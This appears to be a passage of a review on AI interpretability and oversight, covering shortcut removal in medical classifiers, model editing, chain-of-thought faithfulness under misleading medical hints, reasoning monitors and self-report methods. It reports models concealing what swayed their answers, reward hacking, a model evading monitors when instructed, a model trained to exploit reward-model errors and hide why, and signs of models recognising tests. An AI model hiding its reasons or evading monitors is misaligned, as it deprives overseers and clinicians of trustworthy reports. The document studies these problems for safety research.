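Choosing λ₁ is hard. Engineers normally pick the setting that gives the best accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source contain the same shortcut, so a network that uses it will score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

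Like saliency maps, the penalty relies on gradients, which only measure the effect of tiny changes to the input. Removing the metal token altogether might therefore still change the model's answer.

The bigger problem in chest X-rays is that the shortcut may not be confined to one place. An engineer could mark the token, but Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an NIH image reveal the hospital, so a network that can no longer use the corner could pick up the same information from the rest. Even restricting the network to the lungs may fail. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux that picked out the lungs before classifying the image. Its heat maps agreed with the areas that radiologists considered important, so a doctor checking them would have seen nothing wrong, but its results still showed bias from the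 dataset.

### Letting an expert choose between models

Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for cases where nobody knows what to mark. A program trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains a second network that has to reach the answer another way. It repeats this several times, and an expert then picks the network with the most sensible reasons. The method uses the fact that many different models can be equally accurate.

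On the digits with grey squares, the second network already reached normal accuracy. But by the last round some networks had started to use the squares again, so later models in the series are not always better. The method also depends on the expert recognising the right reasons, which is easy with a grey square but hard with a faint difference in image compression.

Other researchers involve people in a model's training. The 2025 survey describes a skin cancer model, built around named concepts, that lets a person remove misleading features while the model is still learning.

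### Deleting features inside the network

Engineers can use sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into features, to remove a shortcut that has no fixed place in the input. Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced a method called SHIFT in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and tested it on a classifier that predicted from short biographies whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Gender matched profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier could fit the labels by learning either one.

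SHIFT works in these steps:

1. Split the activations of the underlying language model into features.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were zero.
3. Have a person inspect the features with the largest effects and decide which are irrelevant to the task.
4. Set those features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
5. If desired, retrain the final classifier on what remains.

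Marks and colleagues then tested the classifier on biographies in which gender no longer predicted profession. All the figures are percentages:

| Classifier | Output matched profession | Output matched gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

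The groups are male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The original classifier had mostly learned gender and misclassified three-quarters of one group. After SHIFT and retraining, it was almost as good as a classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT never used such data. Removing individual neurons worked much worse. Even when balanced data was used to choose the neurons, the classifier identified the profession correctly only 75.5% of the time.

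The engineer doesn't have to suspect gender beforehand, which is an advantage over marking pixels, but someone has to recognise a gender feature when they see it. That is fairly easy when the feature responds to words such as "she" and "her", but a radiologist might not recognise a feature that responds to one manufacturer's scanner.

Later work has reduced the human work or computing time the method needs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the person with a language model that judges which features are relevant. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT, though people still picked out the gender features. Both papers used the same collection of biographies, so their results are weak evidence of how the approach would perform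 on medical data.

A shortcut can also be missing from the dictionary of features. The autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can inspect that remainder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained specialised autoencoders for the biographies and found extra features that accounted for part of a general autoencoder's error. The language model in the original test was also tiny by current standards, and with a larger one the person in step 3 might have many more features to go through.

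### Editing stored knowledge

A language model can also get a fact wrong, such as the maximum dose of a drug. Orgad and colleagues describe model editing, which changes some weights to insert, remove or correct a behaviour without retraining the whole model. Many editing methods treat an MLP layer as a memory. The incoming activation acts as a key, and the layer returns a value that influences the answer.

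In the simplest version, the layer multiplies the key k by a table of weights W. To make it return a new value v for that key, an engineer can replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, but the output for any other key q also changes, by (v − Wk) × (k·q)/(k·k). Suppose the key for a drug's adult dose is (1, 0) and the key for the child's dose is (0.6, 0.8). The fraction (k·q)/(k·k) is then 0.6, so correcting the adult dose shifts the output for the child's dose by 60% as much, even if the child's dose was already right.

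Practical methods choose a change that disturbs other keys less, but an engineer can check for side effects only on questions someone thinks to ask. The engineer also has to know the correct answer and which layer to change. Editing is better suited to wrong facts than to the hospital shortcut, which isn't a single fact with a single correction.

Orgad and colleagues count such targeted repairs among the most useful things interpretability could offer, but call them "not yet fully practical". They note that the alternative, retraining the flawed model, is expensive and can also have unexpected effects. Barez and colleagues warn that people who rely on a model's internals may become falsely confident if their understanding of the model is partial or incorrect.

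### Is it easier just to tell the model?

With a language model, an engineer can often write an instruction instead of editing the model's internals. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on two versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model. The task was to make the model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. One editing method increases a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Another, called difference-in-means, subtracts one average from another to get a direction, as the sleeper-agent detector did, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes.

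A second language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the request and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the request scores 0. This scoring partly accounts for side effects, which matters because other studies cited by Wu and colleagues found that steering with features often damages a model's other abilities.

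Prompting did best, followed by further training on examples (fine-tuning). Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Of the methods that work on the activations, only one that Wu and colleagues had developed themselves came close to prompting and fine-tuning. For detecting a concept, methods such as difference-in-means did best, and sparse autoencoders again did poorly.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders. When they selected and labelled the features with a procedure that learns from labelled examples, steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. This suggests that poor labels partly caused the earlier result. But needing labelled examples makes autoencoders somewhat less appealing, because they are supposed to reveal features that nobody has named yet.

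AxBench's result is only indirect evidence about methods like SHIFT, because AxBench mostly tests whether engineers can add a concept, and repairing a medical model usually means removing one. An X-ray network also can't be prompted, since it accepts only an image. Still, an engineer who wants to change how a language model behaves should try a prompt or fine-tuning first and judge any edit to the model's features against that result.

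### Shortcuts nobody has looked for

Engineers can search a dataset for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one named property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these classifiers can separate sick patients from healthy ones, a diagnostic network could learn to use that property too. The classifiers detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but none of the tested shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

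A clean result covers only the properties on the list. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell the emergency department's portable X-rays from those of the wards with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues worked out why only after looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The wards also had more pneumonia, so a network built for this hospital alone could have used the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

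*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 models and that adding data does not necessarily help. It recommends checking the data thoroughly before training and offers software that selects suspicious images for people to review.

Testing a repaired model at another hospital is a good check, but it can miss shortcuts that also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, about as reliably in new hospitals as in familiar ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that has learned to recognise men will do better than chance in both. They therefore concluded that signs of disease explained only part of the performance the networks kept when tested in Spain.

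Zech and colleagues give an example of a mistaken feature that such a test could miss almost anywhere. X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show a chest tube, because doctors have already begun treatment. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse and still score well at many hospitals. It might then miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who doesn't have a tube yet.

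## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

An X-ray network that relies on a chest tube gives the doctor a diagnosis without reasons. A language model given the same case in words can write several paragraphs before it names the diagnosis. These paragraphs, called the model's chain of thought, might mention the tube if it influenced the answer, and anyone can read them without tools for inspecting activations.

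Language models write one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. At first, people got a chain of thought by asking a model to think out loud. Developers now also train "reasoning models" to write one. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, a program rewards good answers, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of text that led to them.

### Why hard problems need written steps

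The best argument for reading a model's written reasoning comes from how language models compute. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that information in a standard language model moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it again as input.

Suppose a model can carry out five steps in one pass through its layers, where each step depends on the one before, and a problem takes 20. The model then has to write down at least three intermediate results. The answer depends on this text, which serves as the model's working memory. People can usually follow the text because the model learned to write from human language.

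This argument applies only to problems hard enough that the model must write out its reasoning, and even then the text may contain only part of that reasoning. Many medical questions may not be that hard. In the preeclampsia case, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the diagnosis internally without writing it down. A model that has already settled on a diagnosis internally may still write a page of reasoning because it tends to do so. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency a less robust basis for monitoring than a need to write the reasoning out.

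### The hint test

Suppose a doctor adds "I think it's appendicitis" to a question. The model might choose appendicitis because of that remark and then write only about the patient's pain and fever. Researchers test for this as follows:

1. Ask the model a set of multiple-choice questions and record its answers.
2. Ask the same questions again with a hint, such as a sentence naming a wrong option.
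3. Keep the questions where the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning for those answers mentions the hint.

If the hint changes 40 of 100 answers and 10 of the 40 explanations mention it, the score is 10/40, or 25%. The other 30 explanations leave out the hint, even though it changed the answer.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because models choose their words partly at random. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 20% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. Then at least 40 of every 60 hinted answers it gives with the hint, or two-thirds, are due to the hint. If a second model reads the reasoning and detects the hint's influence in half of those 60 answers, the score is 0.5 divided by 0.67, or 0.75.

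A low score is good evidence that the explanations omit a cause, but a high score is less informative because the test covers only the hints that researchers planted. A patient's record may contain other details that affect the model's answer and that nobody thought to test.

An early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), found that the position of the correct option in the examples could sway models' answers, and that their written explanations could omit this influence. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Later papers summarise the results differently. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports that the rate at which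 models disclosed a hint they had been given was often below 20%, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives rates as low as 25% for some types of hint.

### Misleading hints in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Without hints, the models got between 86% and 92% right. Given a wrong hint, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", they chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time, and each model's accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points.

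ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it in 80%, so disclosing the hint did not stop Claude from following it. A model trained to follow instructions may well defer to such a blunt hint. An explanation that then defends option B on medical grounds alone is harder to excuse. A program counted mentions by searching for certain phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones.

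That experiment looked at the explanations the models gave to users. A reasoning model also writes a longer reasoning trace before its visible answer, and Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the two. They added a misleading sentence to 8,627 medical questions, either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. The bare assertion misled the models more often. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the fabricated claim and 49% of the time after the assertion.

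Attributing the assertion to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, compared with only 4 points for attributing it to the patient. That is worrying for hospitals, where staff sometimes copy a mistaken diagnosis from one note to the next until it looks like established history.

For 1,153 of the questions, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether each visible answer mentioned the misleading sentence:

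| Model | Mentioned the fabricated claim | Mentioned the bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 13% |

The first two models have public reasoning traces, and 81% to 98% of those traces mentioned the sentence. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's full trace, and other leading companies also withhold theirs, so a doctor using such a model reads the less informative text.

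GPT-5.4 had followed the bare assertion in 61% of the answers that did not mention it, but had followed the fabricated claim in only 2% of the answers that did not mention that claim. So when an answer doesn't mention a misleading sentence, a doctor can't infer that the sentence had no effect.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found a similar gap between traces and answers. For gpt-oss-120b, 93% of the traces acknowledged the hint and none of the answers did. These figures also depend on the scoring method. In the same study, one automated judge gave an overall faithfulness score of 69.7%, and another method gave 82.6%.

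These results do not show that reasoning traces improved from 25% disclosure in 2025 to more than 90% in 2026, because the models and hints were different. Linzmayer and Elhadad also counted mentions of the misleading sentence in all answers, including those it did not change, and a trace can mention the sentence without any indication that it decided the answer.

### How an unmentioned hint can shape the reasoning

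Researchers disagree about whether a trace is unfaithful just because it omits a hint. The trace may still contain steps that the model used. Linzmayer and Elhadad investigated this with 40 traces in which the smallest model chose the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence.

They cut each trace off at various points, pasted the beginning after the same question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. If the model now tended to choose the wrong option, the influence had to come from the pasted text. For fabricated claims, the model chose the wrong option at least half the time once it was given about 35% of the typical trace, compared with 72% for bare assertions.

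So the text did affect the answer, even though it omitted the sentence that had biased it. A doctor could check each step without learning why the reasoning kept leaning towards one diagnosis. The difference in timing is less certain, because Linzmayer and Elhadad did not compare these traces with ordinary ones, in which the answer may also become fixed late, and they tested only one small model this way.

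Afolabi and colleagues tested whether each stated reason affected the answer. They asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, then redacted one step's quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls this pattern consistent with reasons made up after the answer was reached.

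If a model's diagnosis stays the same after one step of its written reasoning is removed, that is only weak evidence that the reasoning didn't produce the diagnosis, because a sound diagnosis often rests on several findings and should hold without one of them. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing single steps can't capture how the steps work together. They also report that redactions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. But ChatGPT had given only eight wrong answers, and its overall accuracy fell slightly after the redactions.

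A hospital can't substitute accuracy for these tests either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) evaluated several models on 150 medical exam questions and found that their reasoning was often less causally faithful when the answer was correct than when it was incorrect.

### Reading the reasoning as one check among several

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that the chain of thought is incomplete but still want developers to monitor it. A monitor, usually another language model, reads the text and flags anything suspicious so that a person or program can block the action or look more closely. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. A monitor can catch this even if the text leaves out most of the computation.

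Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether a hint changed its answer. Written reasoning can be monitorable in this sense without being faithful. For example, it might reveal every use of a misleading note but misdescribe the rest of the reasoning, so it would help someone catch bad notes but would be useless to an accident investigator. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one does not establish the other.

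Linzmayer and Elhadad measured how well a monitor could pick out medical answers that a misleading sentence had changed. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of normal answers. The monitor caught 46% of the changed answers from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces, or 78% after the researchers described the typical signs of corrupted reasoning. It never caught more than 32% from the visible answers alone. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers worked out those signs from the same data they used for the test.

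If misleading notes were rare, most of the flags from even a monitor that good would be false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 answers are corrupted. The monitor would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 50 others, so only about one flag in seven would be right. That may be acceptable if checking a flagged answer takes only a minute, but about two corrupted answers would still get through.

Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend using monitoring alongside other safety methods. They warn that a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing anything down.

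### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra performed a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning in some tests, only its actions and answers in others, and everything in the rest.

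OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as

g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor flags × share of other cases it correctly passes

A monitor that flags 80% of real cases and passes 90% of the others scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it passes none of the others.

Most of Astra's decline came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly so. The gap between the two models narrowed when their reasoning was longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a different model, compares models only at similar output lengths because length affects such comparisons so much. But when Astra gives a user short reasoning, that reasoning is still harder to monitor than longer reasoning would have been.

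In a health test called "Patient Opinion", Astra scored lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol even when both wrote long reasoning traces. A hint shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's visible answers cited the hint more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a patient who sees only the answer may be better informed than before. However, monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

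OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. This may matter more in the long run, because it weakens the argument that hard problems force a model to write down its steps. A model may also hide its reasons deliberately. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to.

The design of OpenAI's Astra model has added to the concern. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) reports that part of the network feeds its output back into itself several times before producing any text. This lets a model carry out more steps without writing them down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the method further.

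OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests showed that the model respected safety restrictions more reliably than its predecessor. The company says it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning, and it is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations.

### Why grading the reasoning can make it less faithful

A developer who dislikes what a model writes in its chain of thought could train it to write something better. The reward for each attempt might then be

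reward = score for the answer + β × score for the reasoning text

where β sets how much the text counts. If β is zero, the text affects the reward only by helping the model reach a good answer. If β is positive, text that looks good earns extra reward whether or not it describes what the model did.

Suppose a model copies diagnoses from old notes and writes "The note says appendicitis, so I'll choose that", and a grader marks this down. The model can then earn more reward by examining the symptoms properly, or by still copying the diagnosis but writing a paragraph about symptoms. A grader who sees only the text and the answer may score both the same, so training can remove the sentence that revealed the copying without stopping the copying.

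Medical researchers still have good reasons to grade a model's reasoning. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models with rubrics that reward reasoning supported by medical evidence, and reports that both answers and reasoning improve. It calls reasoning "faithful" if the evidence supports it, whether or not it matches the computation that produced the answer. A model's reasoning could therefore become better supported by evidence while matching that computation less closely. Korbak and colleagues don't propose an outright ban on grading reasoning, because they think it might also make models reason more safely.

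Training may make a model's written reasoning less reliable even when the reasoning isn't graded. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers can also change its written reasoning. A penalty for length can make it skip steps that a monitor needs. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet during training Astra became better at following instructions about how to write that reasoning. OpenAI is still investigating why, and considers the change a bad sign because it makes the reasoning less trustworthy.

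Grading pressure also makes it harder to decide whether companies should publish the traces. Linzmayer and Elhadad call withholding them a safety decision that affects every medical system built on the model, because their monitor did much better with an open trace. Korbak and colleagues see a benefit in letting users spot problems, but they fear that companies would then train the published traces to look safe, to avoid embarrassment. They make no recommendation.

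## Can a model report its own internal features?

Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, so some researchers ask language models about their activations instead. Probes and sparse autoencoders can extract information from activations, but interpreting the results takes an expert. If a model could describe its own features in plain sentences, a doctor could ask it whether the patient's asthma had affected the answer.

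The model's reply would be a self-report, which can be correct by luck. A model that answers "Yes, the asthma mattered" may only be repeating what medical texts say about asthma, and anyone who has read those texts could guess the same answer. A model has privileged access if it can describe itself better than an outside observer of its inputs and outputs can.

Researchers check whether a model's self-report is accurate by comparing it with a measurement of the network or the result of an experiment on it. To show that the model has privileged access to its own features, they must also compare its reports with the output of another predictor, such as a different model with the same training or a simple classifier that sees only the input. If the other predictor describes the model equally well, the model's accuracy is not evidence of privileged access.

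### Training a model to describe itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to answer three questions about a target model:

- What kind of text activates this feature?
- If we replace part of the activation with one from another input, does the output change, and to what?
- If we remove the hint from this exam question, does the answer change, and to what?

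The correct answers came from outside methods. Automated programs had already labelled the features, and the researchers answered the other two questions by patching activations and by rerunning the target without the hint. Training then minimised the average of

−log p(E | q)

where q is a question, E is the outside method's answer and p is the probability that the model being trained gives to that answer.

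A feature is a list of numbers, so nobody can type it into a question. Li and colleagues instead inserted the numbers where the model would normally receive its representation of a word. For most of the feature tests, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They kept the target's weights fixed and fine-tuned a copy to explain the target's features. They use "self-explaining" loosely, because fine-tuning makes the copy slightly different from the target.

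They tested the copy on 1,550 features that it had not seen in training. Another language model rated how well each description matched the existing label. They also tested it on full activations, which combine many features and have no labels. For these, a program used the description to predict how strongly the pattern would appear at each word of a text, and the score was the correlation with the true strengths. Both scores are out of 100:

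| Model giving the description | Unseen features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training data and copies its label. The trained copy did much better than this on unseen features, so it had learned to do more than look up labels. It also needed only 0.8% of the training data to match that method. But on full activations, the untrained copy already scored 43.3 (counting the best of five attempts), so training added little.

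Some of the gap between 49.7 and 21.1 comes from the format of the activations, so it is weaker evidence of privileged access than it looks. Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama model needed a converter to translate the target's activations into their own format. The larger Llama scored 12.6 on full activations when its converter started from random numbers, and 33.8 when the converter had been trained in advance to match the two models' activations. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, did about as well as the target's own copy. Li and colleagues suggest that similar activations lead to better explanations, so a close relative may have nearly the same advantage as the model itself.

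The question about hints avoids this problem because it contains only text. Without training, the target model, Qwen3-8B, predicted the effect of removing the hint exactly right 9% of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the answer changed in about half. A trained copy was exactly right 83% of the time, compared with 58% for a Llama model that had the same training. Training can therefore greatly improve a model's reports of how a hint affects its answers.

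The copy may have done this by working out its answer with the hint and again without it, then comparing the two. Llama would do this less accurately because it would often answer the questions differently. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel make a similar point in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) about an experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed outside model. Being able to rerun a decision gives a model an advantage over an outside observer, but it doesn't require the model to inspect how it made the decision.

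The scores also depend on imperfect labels. The trained copy's descriptions of unseen features predicted those features' activations slightly better than the labels did, which Li and colleagues attribute to errors in the labels. They advise checking self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### Reports that follow a change in behaviour

Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make decisions using randomly chosen weights. For example, a model might learn to count a patient's oxygen level three times as heavily as age. The models then reported their weights accurately. They could not have guessed random weights from general knowledge, and the study had strong controls against the models inferring them from the questions.

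Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training. A model could then report "I give oxygen the most weight" without monitoring the current decision. The report would be right as long as the model kept deciding the same way, but it could be wrong about an unusual patient or after further training.

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its answers go out of date when the model changes. Suppose a model diagnoses appendicitis only because a doctor suggested it. The correct explanation is that the answer would change without the suggestion. If later training makes the model ignore such suggestions, that explanation becomes false, but a model that had memorised it would keep giving it.

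The researchers collected explanations of a model's original behaviour and trained the model to reproduce them by minimising

error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

The second term penalises the model for answering ordinary questions differently from before. Some of its answers changed anyway, and the researchers looked at cases where the old explanation no longer fitted. Although the model had been trained only on explanations of its old behaviour, its explanations matched its current behaviour in 79% of these cases for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of Reddit stories and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. When λ was zero, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

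Guo and colleagues then copied activations between pairs of exam questions and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. Positions in the network that strongly affected one also tended to affect the other, with a correlation of 0.89 (0.53 for the model trained with λ at zero). This suggests that the model produces its explanations partly with the computation that produces its answers, which is better evidence of faithfulness than matching outputs alone. But the explanations cover only the effect of one cue chosen by the researchers, who do not claim that models can report all their internal computations.

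### Turning an activation into text and back

The method that Li and colleagues used needs an outside answer for every training question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two further copies of the target model:

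1. A program takes an activation h from one layer of the target.
2. The first copy, called the verbaliser, receives h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, called the reconstructor, receives only z and produces a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² smaller.

The researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

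share of variation explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the share is 0.7. The finished systems reached shares of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the text did turn to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. When they later paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

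Editing a description can also change what the target does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between the two to the target's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

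Barez and colleagues generally do not count such descriptions as self-reports, because a separate model writes them. They accept that the distinction is not sharp, since the separate model often starts as a copy of the one it describes.

### A fault in the training data

During development, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on one message that had received a Russian reply. Its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and hardly mentioned any others.

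This made the researchers suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the data. The descriptions alone would have been weak evidence, but they led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check.

### The auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Its training documents described a fictitious Oxford study of 52 of these errors, including overrating recipes that contain chocolate and advice that avoids sending people to a doctor. The model had learned to act on 47 of them and to hide why. An AI agent acting as auditor had to find the common cause of this odd behaviour.

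According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors using the verbaliser found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. Without the verbaliser, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

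An auditor that fails at least 85% of the time can't be used to clear a model of suspicion. The result also depended on the choice of layer. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. The researchers had also extended an earlier study's grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems reasonable but makes success easier for an auditor with tools of this kind. When auditors could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, they often found the fictitious study that way, and the verbaliser gave no extra benefit.

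The descriptions can also reveal that a model is treating a situation as a test, which matters because it may behave differently in real use. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote that it was being tested. The figure was under 1% for real conversations on Claude's website. Nobody can check these figures directly, but the signs became rarer when researchers made the tests look more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were picking up something real. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare situations, because the method can miss cases. In a blackmail test, for example, mentions of being tested were more common in the model's written text than in the descriptions.

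### Invented details

Verbalisers often produce false details. In the rabbit example, the description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that was not in the text. The rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

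A reader can catch these errors by looking at the original text, but it is much harder to check a statement that the model was planning an answer or suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that a statement about the text was true. General themes were right more often than names and quotations, and true statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual statements. These signs may not work as well for statements about the model's internal processing, which the researchers had no way to score.

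Asking a direct question about an activation can make a made-up answer harder to spot. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer such questions, for example "What language is this text in?" Researchers train it on conversations in which an earlier instruction reveals the right answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built some, rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. They asked one oracle why a model had given a certain answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, and its answer was a made-up story about memorable brand names. Their training recipe was minimal, so better oracles may make fewer such mistakes. But a question always suggests what kind of answer would sound right, a cue the verbaliser doesn't get.

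A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour. The model may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations. They don't know how common such cases are, but the problem did not seem to limit their own audits.

The verbaliser also needs a lot of compute. It writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a long medical conversation is impractical, and someone has to choose which activations to read.

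### Planting a concept and asking about it

Researchers usually can't tell whether a self-report is right because they don't know what the activation represents. In a concept-injection experiment, they put the concept there themselves:

1. Find a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as "volcano", in the model's activations.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought", and ask whether it detects one.
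3. In some trials, add the list to the activations while the model reads the question. In others, add nothing.
4. Check whether the model reports an injection only when there was one, and whether it names the right concept.

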